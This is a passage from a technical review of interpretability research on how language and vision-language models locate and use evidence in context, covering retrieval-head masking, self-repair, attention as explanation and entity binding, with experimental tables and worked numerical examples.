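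Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with inputs of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In models from four families, 3 to 6% of the heads qualified, while 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. Models derived from the same base model had largely the same retrieval heads, even after further training on long inputs or on chat, so these heads probably form during the original training. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the score can miss heads that fetch evidence by meaning, for instance when a model paraphrases.

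### Masking retrieval heads

Masking a head is meant to remove its contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. Wu and colleagues masked the heads with the highest scores and, for comparison, the same number of other heads chosen at random. The results below are from the conference version of their paper (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The first row is for a version of Llama-2-7B trained on long inputs, and the others are for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

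| Test | Heads masked | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | 20 | – | 63.6 | 94.7 |
| Questions about news articles | 50 | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| Questions about news articles | 100 | 55.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| Maths problems, step by step | 50 | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 |
| Maths problems, step by step | 100 | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| Exam questions, answer only | 50 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 |
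| Exam questions, answer only | 100 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The news results are the clearest. The articles were too recent for the model to know, so it had to find the answers in the text. Masking 100 random heads had almost no effect on these results. On the exam questions, which mostly test general knowledge, masking retrieval heads did no more damage than masking random ones.

The maths results are harder to interpret. Masking 50 retrieval heads lowered the score by 23 points, but masking 50 random heads lowered it by 10.7, so almost half of the loss may come from general damage to the model. The remaining loss does look like a loss of access to the question. In one problem about the cost of shorts, pants and shoes, the model with 100 retrieval heads masked added up the shorts and the pants but left out the shoes. Wu and colleagues also report that masking hardly affects maths when the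 model has to answer without writing out steps. However, the unmasked model solved only 2.5% of the problems that way, so its score could hardly fall.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a text of about 10,000 tokens. They disabled the 32 heads of Qwen3-8B that attended most broadly to the records, at the position where the model gives its count. This changed the count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, against 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Disabling six heads of Gemma-4-E4B changed the count by 24.7%, against 6.0% for random heads. Choosing random heads from the same layers is a stricter control, because heads at some depths may matter more than others. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) reports a comparable result for pictures. Disabling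 eight heads of Qwen3.5-4B lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while disabling random heads from the same layers left it unchanged.

Shan and colleagues also traced where the count information was at different depths. In Qwen3-8B, patching the hidden states at the records' positions had a large effect in the first layer and almost none after layer 23. The retrieval heads lie mostly in layers 22 to 29. Patching the final layer's state at the answer position transferred the other prompt's count in 95.8% of cases. These results are what one would expect if the heads move the information from the records to the answer. Gemma's results fit this explanation less well, because patching the records had little effect after layer 18, well before the retrieval heads in layers 30 to 36.

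### Heads that fetch a word and heads that translate it

Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for heads that fetch a word in one language while the model writes its equivalent in another. They put an English needle into an English text and had the model answer in, say, German. A head got credit when it attended most to the English word matching the German word being written. Patel and colleagues call high-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. Another language model matched words across the two languages, and about a third of its matches were wrong in a check against a human annotator. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval heads for English were also among the top 15 retrieval-transition heads.

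They then masked 25 heads of each kind and tested the models on tasks where the question and answer were in the same language. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four languages for maths and five for exam questions.

| Test | Model | No masking | Random heads | Retrieval heads | Retrieval-transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
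| Maths problems | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| Exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |

Masking retrieval-transition heads lowered scores by only 2 to 5 points more than masking retrieval heads on two tests of finding an answer in a passage. On English maths problems, masking the retrieval-transition heads cut Llama's score from 73.2% to 3.6%, although the task required no translation. These heads evidently do more than fetch foreign words, and masking them may simply damage the model's ability to write.

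The errors support this suspicion. Patel and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without masking but incorrectly under both kinds of masking. A larger language model, Qwen3-235B, sorted the wrong answers into loss of coherence (garbled or repetitive text), failure to retrieve (fluent text with missing or invented information) and other. For the English exam questions, it labelled 87% of the errors under retrieval-head masking as failures to retrieve and 10% as losses of coherence. Under retrieval-transition masking, the shares were 69% and 31%. In German, losses of coherence made up 13% of errors under retrieval-head masking and 64% under retrieval-transition masking. In Swahili, which Qwen2.5-7B handles poorly even without masking, they made up 84% under retrieval-head masking. One of the researchers relabelled 50 answers without seeing Qwen3-235B's labels and agreed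 with 39 of them.

"Failure to retrieve" covers much more here than failure to locate evidence. In one example from the judging model's instructions, a model correctly works out the answer −9 and then states that −9 is not among the options, although option B is −9. The model may not have attended to option B, or it may have attended to it without this affecting what it wrote, and the text of the answer can't show which.

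### Separating where a head reads from what it writes

Masking is supposed to remove both where a head reads and what it writes, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of the two the model needed. Patel and colleagues describe masking a head by replacing all of its attention scores with the same large negative number. But the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so four equal scores give weights of 0.25 each, however negative they are. If the code follows the published formula, the masked head still writes an average over the whole text.

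Copying only the attention weights from one run to another separates where a head reads from what it reads there. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, using transformers that apply the same layers several times. Each input is a list of links between nodes, and the model has to follow the link from its current node. In the first run, the model is at C, which leads to D. In the second, it is at A, which leads to B, but the list also contains a link from C to E. Without intervention, the model answers D in the first run and B in the second.

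Copying a head's attention weights from the first run into the second should make the head read the entry for C, which contains E in the second run. Copying the head's whole output instead should carry over D. In a small model trained on this task, copying the weights produced E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the output produced D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a language model of the same type, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8% on a version of the task in plain sentences. Experimenters can therefore change where a head reads without changing the content there. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes similar separate patches for vision-language models, one for the keys that determine where a head looks and one for the values it reads there.

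Suppose the model in the service manual example answers "12" for the pump, but "18" when neutral text of the same length replaces the valve's sentence. An experimenter could test why by copying the retrieval heads' attention weights from the correct run into the failed one. If the answer changes to "18", the heads were reading from the wrong place, which is a locating failure. If it stays "12" even though the heads now attend to the pump's sentence, the problem is in what they extract or in how the rest of the network uses it.

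### Self-repair

Backup components can make masking results misleading, just as they can with patching. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they disabled one attention layer, another compensated, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but disabling the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, though its size varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from the rescaling step before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the final vector, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

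On prompts like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favors "Mary" over "John" by an average of 2.57 logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling the three heads that mainly write the name reduces this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. Disabling only the three main heads would therefore make them seem unimportant.

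Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They argue that some components are counterweights, which always oppose the main component, and that disabling the main component also removes their opposition. Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later component subtracts 40% of that, or 1.2. Disabling the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 1.8 instead of 3, and it looks as if a backup had supplied the missing 1.2. To distinguish the two accounts, they weakened the main signal in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should respond in proportion from the start. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention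 could reach also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven were counterweights. The extra damage from joint removal does not refute this account, because proportional counterweights would produce it as well.

A small effect from masking does not prove that a head has a small role. Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads partly compensate for each other. With only some of them masked, a model might recall Dolores Park from the needle but forget the sandwich to be eaten there. *HydraHead* (2026) also warns that disabling heads one at a time understates the role of those with backups. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), disabling parts of single retrieval heads was uninformative because the models performed too well for the damage to show, so the experimenters intervened on 30 heads at once. But masking many heads can have a large effect even if those heads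 have no special role. Masking 100 random heads, for example, halved Mistral's accuracy on maths. Compensation between heads does not undermine the large effects of masking retrieval heads, because it makes effects smaller.

### From necessary heads to actual errors

Masking retrieval heads can turn a model's right answers into wrong ones. But when an intact model answers wrongly, these heads have not necessarily failed, because a strong prior could also cause the error. Even a necessary head may not have the role that a researcher assigns to it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a stricter test, which necessary heads can still fail. The test copies heads' activations from one prompt into a matched prompt that asks for a different computation, then checks whether the model switches to the first prompt's computation.

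Wu and colleagues examined some errors made by unmasked models. When a model extracted the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When it invented an answer, they attended mostly to the first token, which often receives attention that serves no purpose. Both patterns suggest that the model failed to locate the evidence, but Wu and colleagues don't report how common either pattern is. Heads chosen by their average score may also be the wrong ones to examine for a particular error. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads that copy text change from token to token, and that masking those active at a given step does more damage than masking the same number from a fixed list.

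A repair experiment gives more direct evidence about what causes actual errors. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on the Wikipedia questions from *Lost in the Middle*, each with 20 documents. They selected the heads that attended most to the one relevant document while the model answered. On questions the model got right, the top head put 29% of its attention on the relevant document and 13% on the most-attended irrelevant one. On questions it got wrong only when the other documents were present, the head put 11% on the relevant document and 20% on the most-attended irrelevant one.

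They then increased the attention that the top heads gave to the relevant document. If a head gives the document a share π of its attention, the intervention changes this to π^τ, where τ is below 1, and shrinks the other weights to match. With τ = 0.1, a share of 0.11 becomes 0.80. Applied to 20 heads, this raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. Increasing attention in fewer than 20 random heads, at a milder τ of 0.3, raised it by less than 0.3 points. Only 8.4% of the answers were still wrong, so more attention to the relevant document was enough to correct at least 33 of the 41 errors per hundred questions.

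These were not necessarily all locating failures. The model answered only 84.7% of the questions correctly when given the relevant document alone, so the intervention also corrected some errors that occur without other documents to confuse it with. It doesn't change how a head divides its attention within the document, so it probably corrected these errors by giving the document more influence on the answer. The same could happen in the longer prompts. If full attention to "18" adds 3 to its logit and a prior adds 1 to the logit of "12", a head with a weight of 0.11 on "18" adds only 0.33, which is too little to outweigh the prior, while a weight of 0.80 adds 2.4, which is enough. More attention can therefore compensate for a strong prior as well as for a poor search.

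The intervention also requires someone to tell the model which document is relevant. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues trained directions that they add to the heads' queries and keys and that need no labels at test time. In the best setting, the directions raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, about a quarter of the gain from the labelled intervention. They shifted attention to the text mostly from the first tokens of the prompt, while attention to the irrelevant documents stayed the same or rose slightly.

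## Image questions: attention on the right region, wrong answer

Vision-language models also give wrong answers about things that a picture clearly shows. Their vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called an image token. A language model then processes the image tokens together with the tokens of the question. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model gives these wrong answers because it misses the relevant part of the picture or because it attends to that part without using it. They concluded from attention weights that the second often happens.

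Their questions came from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the part of each picture that contains the answer. Most of the questions are about text in photographs, scanned documents, receipts and infographics. An image patch counts as evidence if it overlaps a box. For each layer, Liu and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads and then used two measures. One of them, relative attention per token, is the average attention that a group of tokens receives, divided by the average over the whole input. Image tokens always got less attention per token than text tokens, but the balance shifted towards the image in deeper layers.

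The second measure is the AUROC of a layer's attention, which here is the chance that the layer gives a random evidence patch more attention than a random other patch in the same picture. On 100 questions about text in photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 0.84 over all 32 layers and 0.92 over its four best layers. Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.65 over all layers and 0.80 over its four best. The best layers are in the middle of LLaVA and near the end of Qwen2.5-VL, while in Gemma 3 they appear every few layers.

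Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers gave evidence patches more attention than other patches, whether the answer was right or wrong. They call attending to the evidence but still answering wrongly "seeing but not believing". In one example, the model attended to the right region but made up a link between "logitech" and "nano receiver", which they attribute to how often the two terms occur together in training text.

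### Averages and individual errors

Evidence patches can get more attention than other patches and still not get enough. Suppose an image has 500 patches, ten of them contain the evidence, and each of the ten gets five times the average attention of an image patch. Together they get only 10% of the attention to the image. The AUROC could still be perfect, because it depends only on how the patches rank by attention.

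Averaging attention over many questions also hides differences between them. Suppose that in 60 of 100 wrong answers, evidence patches get seven times the average attention, and in the other 40 they get the average. The mean is 4.6 times the average, which looks like strong attention to the evidence, although 40 of the errors show no sign that the model located it. Averaging over heads can mislead in the same way. If two of 32 heads carry the content to the answer and both attend to the wrong line of a receipt, the other 30 can still make the average look right.

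A better test is to compare how much attention the evidence gets when the model answers correctly and when it answers wrongly. Liu and colleagues plot both, but they discuss only the gap between evidence and other patches and give no figures for the gap between right and wrong answers. In the long-document experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the model's top head gave the relevant document more than twice an equal share of its attention even when the answer was wrong. Taken alone, that could have suggested that the model found the evidence but failed to use it. But the share was much larger when the answer was right, and raising it corrected most of the errors.

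In other tasks, attention is nearly the same in successes and failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word. When the model was very likely to use the word anyway, the word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and "Do not" got 0.6% in both. Unless averaging over attention heads hides a difference, these failures probably come from what the heads extracted or from later processing.

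It is also unclear whether the attention to the evidence depends on the question. Text in a photograph may attract attention whatever the user asks. In the layers that Liu and colleagues selected, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.92 for text in photographs but only 0.73 to 0.84 for infographics, where text is everywhere. But infographics may be harder, and the layers were the best ones for photographs, so the gap could have other causes. Asking about a different part of the same picture would show whether the attention moves with the question.

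### Attention during long reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so measuring attention at one token may miss much of how it changes. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) followed attention through the whole response in three such models, GLM-4.6V-Flash and two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking. They drew boxes around the evidence for 300 questions from each of three benchmarks and measured attention at seven points, from the first token of the reasoning to the last token of the answer. Attention to the evidence fell by 57 to 91% in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was GLM's on HallusionBench, which uses misleading pictures. There, the share of all attention that went to the evidence fell from 2.8% to 0.3%.

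They call this evidence collapse, but some of the drop would occur even if the evidence kept the same attention scores, because the softmax divides attention among all available tokens and the reasoning keeps adding more. If the exponentials of the scores sum to 20 for the evidence and 980 for all other tokens, the evidence gets 2% of the attention. If the reasoning then adds tokens whose exponentials sum to 2,000, the evidence gets 0.67%, a drop of two thirds. In both Qwen models, the evidence's share of the attention to the image rose, from about 12% to 16% for the smaller model on HallusionBench.

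A drop in attention to the image may also be harmless if the model has already written down what it needs from the picture. On MathVista, a benchmark of maths questions about pictures, all of GLM's confident answers with little attention to the image were correct. On MMMU_Pro, which asks expert-level science questions, a third of such answers were wrong, compared with 6% of confident answers with more attention to the image. However, each low-attention group had only about six to eight answers.

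Raghu and Pandev also compared right and wrong answers, but they measured only attention to the whole image. At the last token of the answer, wrong answers had less attention to the image than right ones in all nine combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The gap was largest on HallusionBench. On MathVista, wrong answers started with more attention to the image than right ones but dropped below them during the reasoning. At least some errors therefore come with too little attention to the image, which would not show up when comparing attention to the evidence with attention to other patches.

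Their results also limit the claim about deep layers. They ranked layers by AUROC, as Liu and colleagues had, and the best layers in both Qwen3-VL models were the first six. The language model has done little processing at that depth, so attention to the evidence is a poor sign that it has worked out the answer.

### Highlighting the evidence

Liu and colleagues also used the attention maps to edit the picture. Their method, Visual Evidence Augmentation, starts with 100 questions that have boxes, ranks the model's layers by AUROC and keeps the best tenth. For each new question, the model processes the picture and the question once, and the method averages the attention of the chosen layers for every patch. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as any of its neighbours, the method treats it as noise and replaces its score with the neighbours' average. Next, it blurs the map to avoid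 hard edges. Finally, it multiplies each pixel by

α + (1 − α)e,

where e is the smoothed score at that pixel and α is 0.5. A pixel with a score of 1 keeps its full brightness, one with a score of 0.2 keeps 60%, and one with a score of 0 keeps half. The model then answers from the edited picture. A new prompt tells it to use only words from the picture, "especially those in the highlighted region".

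The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Source of the attention map | Original picture | Highlighted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | the model itself | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | the model itself | 69.3 | 75.8 |
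| Gemma-3-4B | the model itself | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | the model itself | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.3 | 82.9 |

The average gain is 5.7 points. Half of the models used a map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because extracting their own attention took too much memory. One of these, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had the largest gain on any dataset, from 48.4% to 75.3% on text in photographs. That gain shows that Qwen's attention located the evidence, but it doesn't show whether LLaVA's did. The four models that used their own maps gained 5.5 points on average, so the method also works without a map from another model.

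Even these gains do not show that the original errors were use failures. Darkening most of the picture changes the input to every layer, including those of the vision encoder, so the model searches again with less competing content. This could correct the error if the heads that fetch the answer first read the wrong line of a receipt and that line is now dark. It could also correct the error if they read the right line but a prior outweighed it, because the right line now gets more attention, just as extra attention could in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

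The new prompt may also contribute. Liu and colleagues tried a prompt that asked the model to focus on the relevant evidence, and it changed scores on the original pictures by less than a point, but that prompt did not restrict the answer to words from the picture. A rival method that finds the relevant regions from gradients instead of attention weights gained 4.4 points on average, so a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on reading attention. It would help to highlight the human-drawn box as a gold-target control, and to highlight a random region to show how much of the benefit comes from the edit and the prompt alone.

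A related method for text includes something close to the second control. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, found that deeper layers of language models also give more attention per token to evidence sentences than to other sentences, in both right and wrong answers. SelfElicit averages attention over the last half of the layers and over the tokens of each sentence. It then places markers around every sentence that scores at least half as high as the top one, and the prompt explains that the markers show important evidence. On HotpotQA, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the whole text as important raised it only to 60.7%, so the choice of sentences accounts for most of the gain. (The method doesn't always help: on questions about news articles, Mistral-7B's score fell from 61.4% to 60.6%.)

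The attention maps evidently contain useful information about where the evidence is. But in SelfElicit's main example, the model needs two facts and misses the second, which is in a sentence about when SAS was founded. Liu and colleagues describe this sentence as "initially overlooked", which would make the error a failure to find evidence.

### Miscounting what the picture shows

Attention maps do not show what information a model has about the region it attends to. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, looked for this information directly. They showed five leading models of the time pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered all the counting questions about the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 17% of those about the altered ones, where 76% of their answers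 fit the original. Vo and colleagues also report that models can attend to the correct regions and still answer wrongly.

Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. A probe on the vision encoder's output classified 95.3% of pictures correctly, and one on the language model's last layer classified 89.1% correctly. The model itself was right for only 49.7%, because it answered "4" for nearly every five-legged animal. They conclude that the language model overrides what the vision encoder detects.

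There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the image generator drew a normal animal and then added a leg in a separate step, so the probes may have detected traces of the editing instead of the leg. Second, on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which the model has no familiar number to fall back on, the last-layer probe was right every time but the model was right only 65.5% of the time. A conflict between prior knowledge and the picture cannot explain that gap, so this model seems to be bad at turning decodable information into a count even without such a conflict.

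Removing the background raised the five larger models' accuracy from 17% to 38%. This gain also has more than one explanation, because the change both removes cues that suggest the usual number and makes the parts easier to find.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

In 2019, two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested an older type of text model. A recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a state for each word, and a single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states. They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the word's input (the gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Agreement was mostly weak. On film reviews,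 the rank correlation with the gradients was 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65. The correlation was probably lower for the recurrent network because its state for one word also contains information about other words.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often hardly affected the prediction. An optimiser could often find very different weights that kept the prediction within 0.01 of the original. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the prediction stayed the same. Jain and Wallace argued that it is misleading to name either word as the reason. One exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words are probably decisive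 and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model computes its attention weights from parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

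They ran four tests. First, they retrained the models with equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by less than 0.01, so shuffling weights there proves little. On the diabetes notes, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Second, they retrained the original model from eight random starting points. On some data the weights varied considerably between runs, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

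For the third test, they gave the trained weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the trained weights and 0.863 with equal ones. Finally, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the weights differed less than those found by searching on individual texts. With these weights, the simple network scored only 0.700 on the film reviews.

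Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist and that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Their third test shows that trained weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that those words determined a particular prediction. The image-highlighting results support the same limited conclusion. Qwen's attention maps helped LLaVA much as the trained weights helped the simple network, but a map can indicate where the relevant evidence is without showing what produced the answer.

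*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a survey that found the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed improvements, including one that accounts for the size of the vector a head copies. For a single head, this means measuring the length of A_ij · W_O W_V x_j instead of the attention weight A_ij alone. A position with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. This measure shows when a head attends to a token but copies almost nothing from it, though not what the copied vector contains. In image models, the vision encoder has also mixed information between patches, so a vector from the evidence region may describe other regions too.

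### Blocking attention to the region

A more direct test is to block attention to the evidence patches and see whether the answer changes. Before the softmax, the experimenter sets the attention scores from the answer position to those patches to minus infinity, in all layers or selected ones. The weights on the patches become exactly zero, the other weights increase so that the total is still one, and the heads can no longer copy anything from the patches to the answer position.

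Suppose a receipt shows a total of 18 dollars, the model answers "12", and its attention map is brightest at the correct line. The logit of "18" minus the logit of "12" is −0.5. Blocking the line could have three different results:

- The difference falls to −2.5. The line was pushing the answer towards "18" by 2 logits, but something else outweighed it. This is a use failure.
- The difference stays at −0.5. Nothing that the heads copied from the line affected the choice between the two numbers, however much attention the line received.
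- The difference rises to 0.3 and the model answers "18". Information from the line was causing the error, perhaps because the vision encoder misread the number.

All three cases could have the same attention map. The experimenter should also block the evidence for questions the model answers correctly. If blocking it lowers the right answer's logit by 6 on those questions but by only 2 on the ones the model gets wrong, the evidence had less influence when the model was wrong, even if it received just as much attention.

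An unchanged answer would not prove that the model ignored the evidence. Liu and colleagues put the question after the picture in their prompts, so information from the region can reach the question's tokens in an early layer and pass through them to the answer position later. The experimenter therefore has to block attention to the region from all later tokens, not only from the answer position. Even then, the vision encoder may have spread some of the same information to neighbouring patches, and other heads may compensate, as they do when someone masks a retrieval head. Blocking the same number of other patches that receive similar attention would show how much of any effect comes from the disruption itself.

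Raghu and Pandev describe their attention results as correlational and call for interventions such as activation patching. The knows-but-misreports diagnosis needs a test like patching, because blocking can show that a region influences the answer but not that the model has read "18" from it. Testing that would require patching in a state from a receipt with a different total and checking whether the answer changes to match.

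## Recalling a value from the prompt: wrong outputs with a readable right answer

Researchers have run patching tests of this kind on text, mostly on short lists that link names to values. They call this linking "binding". In the service manual, a model has to bind 18 months to the pump and 12 months to the valve, because knowing which parts and numbers the text mentions is not enough. Two studies from 2026 report that language models often output the wrong value in such tasks, although a probe can read the right one from their hidden states. Earlier experiments on models that answer correctly show how to test binding causally.

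### How models link names to values

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model tags both members of a pair with the same label, a binding ID, and answers by looking for the value whose tag matches that of the name. If the tags are vectors that the model adds to its hidden states, the states at the k-th name e and the k-th value a are

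f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k),

where the f terms encode the words and the b terms encode the tag.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by intervention. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags. The model answered at least 99% of the questions correctly without intervention. When they swapped the tags of the two countries, it answered 0% correctly for the first person and 3% for the second, because it gave each person the other's city. Swapping the tags of the two names had almost the same effect. Swapping both restores the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Using random vectors of the same length instead left accuracy at 97% or more. Since changing the binding information changes the answer as predicted, the model causally uses it.

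The model handled these lists of two or three pairs almost without error. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), which traced binding to a subspace that encodes the order of the pairs, also found a causal effect. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) want to decode whole statements, such as "Greg is a nurse", to catch answers that are unfaithful to the text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar use for another subspace. Such monitoring works only if the model still represents the text correctly when it answers wrongly, which is close to the knows-but-misreports diagnosis.

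Binding becomes less reliable on longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways of looking up a value. Suppose a prompt contains the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and a question about Tim. The experimenter patches in the last token's state from a second prompt, where the question is about Ann, who comes second in the list and loves pie. The model should now answer "jam" if the state carries a position ("the second pair"), "ale" if it carries the name, and "pie" if it carries a pointer to the answer word itself.

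Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied this test to nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from nearby groups. The name and the pointer gave sharper signals there. A formula that combines all three predicted Gemma-2-2B's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, while position alone reached 0.44.

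If an imprecise position signal makes a model retrieve the value from a neighbouring pair, the model has failed to locate the right value, even though that value is still in the prompt and may also be somewhere in the hidden states. Researchers have to rule out this error before they can claim that the model knew the right answer.

### No answer or the wrong answer

Karim and colleagues used two tasks in which the value to recall is a single common word. In the first, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the model must give the value of KEY1. In the second, the prompt sets the same key to three values in turn, and the model must give the first. The main experiments used filler that repeats the competing value a dozen times. For scoring, each question has a set C of about 50 candidate words: the right value, its competitors and 48 others.

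They sort errors with two margins, computed from the logits z. The gate margin is the best candidate's logit minus the best logit of any other token:

max_{v in C} z(v) − max_{x not in C} z(x).

If it is negative, the model outputs something that is not a candidate, such as a punctuation mark, and has not entered answer mode. The value margin is the right value's logit minus that of the best wrong candidate:

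z(V) − max_{v in C, v ≠ V} z(v).

Suppose the correct answer, "apple", has a logit of 6, "banana" has 8 and a line break has 7. The gate margin is 1 and the value margin is −2, so the model chooses the wrong candidate, "banana". If the line break had a logit of 9 instead, the value margin would still be −2, but the error would count as a failure to enter answer mode.

With 256 tokens of filler, 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors on the first task were wrong candidates. For Llama-3.2-3B with 2,048 tokens, the share was 98%. Karim and colleagues conclude that models usually enter answer mode and then pick the wrong value, but this depends on the filler. With 1,024 tokens, 97% of Qwen's errors were wrong candidates when the filler repeated the competing value, and none were when it repeated a single neutral token. In a further task with only one key, Qwen answered 24% of the questions correctly, although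 the right value had the highest logit of all candidates in 91%. In those cases, the right answer could be read from the candidates' logits without a probe.

The split also doesn't distinguish failures to find the value from failures to use it. A model that answers "banana" may have read the wrong line, or it may have read the right one but the repetitions outweighed it. Karim and colleagues place both kinds of error at the readout stage, after the model has encoded the right value, but that claim needs separate evidence.

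### Available and used information

To show it, they compare the information available to the network with the information it uses. Let V be the right value, H the final-layer state at the answer position, and Y the candidate with the highest logit. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The available information is I(V; H), the used information is I(V; Y), and the routing efficiency mentioned earlier is I(V; Y) / I(V; H). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A value drawn from fifty equally likely ones carries ln 50, or 3.91 nats.

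Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a minimum amount of information. If the M values are equally likely and the error rate is ε, then

I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1),

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B to name the right value among the 50 candidates. On the first task with 256 tokens of filler, it was right on 73.9% of the errors in which the model chose a wrong candidate. With ε = 0.261, the bound is 3.91 − 0.57 − 1.02, or about 2.32 nats. The model's own best candidate was right in 25.5% of all trials, which gives a bound of only about 0.45 nats.

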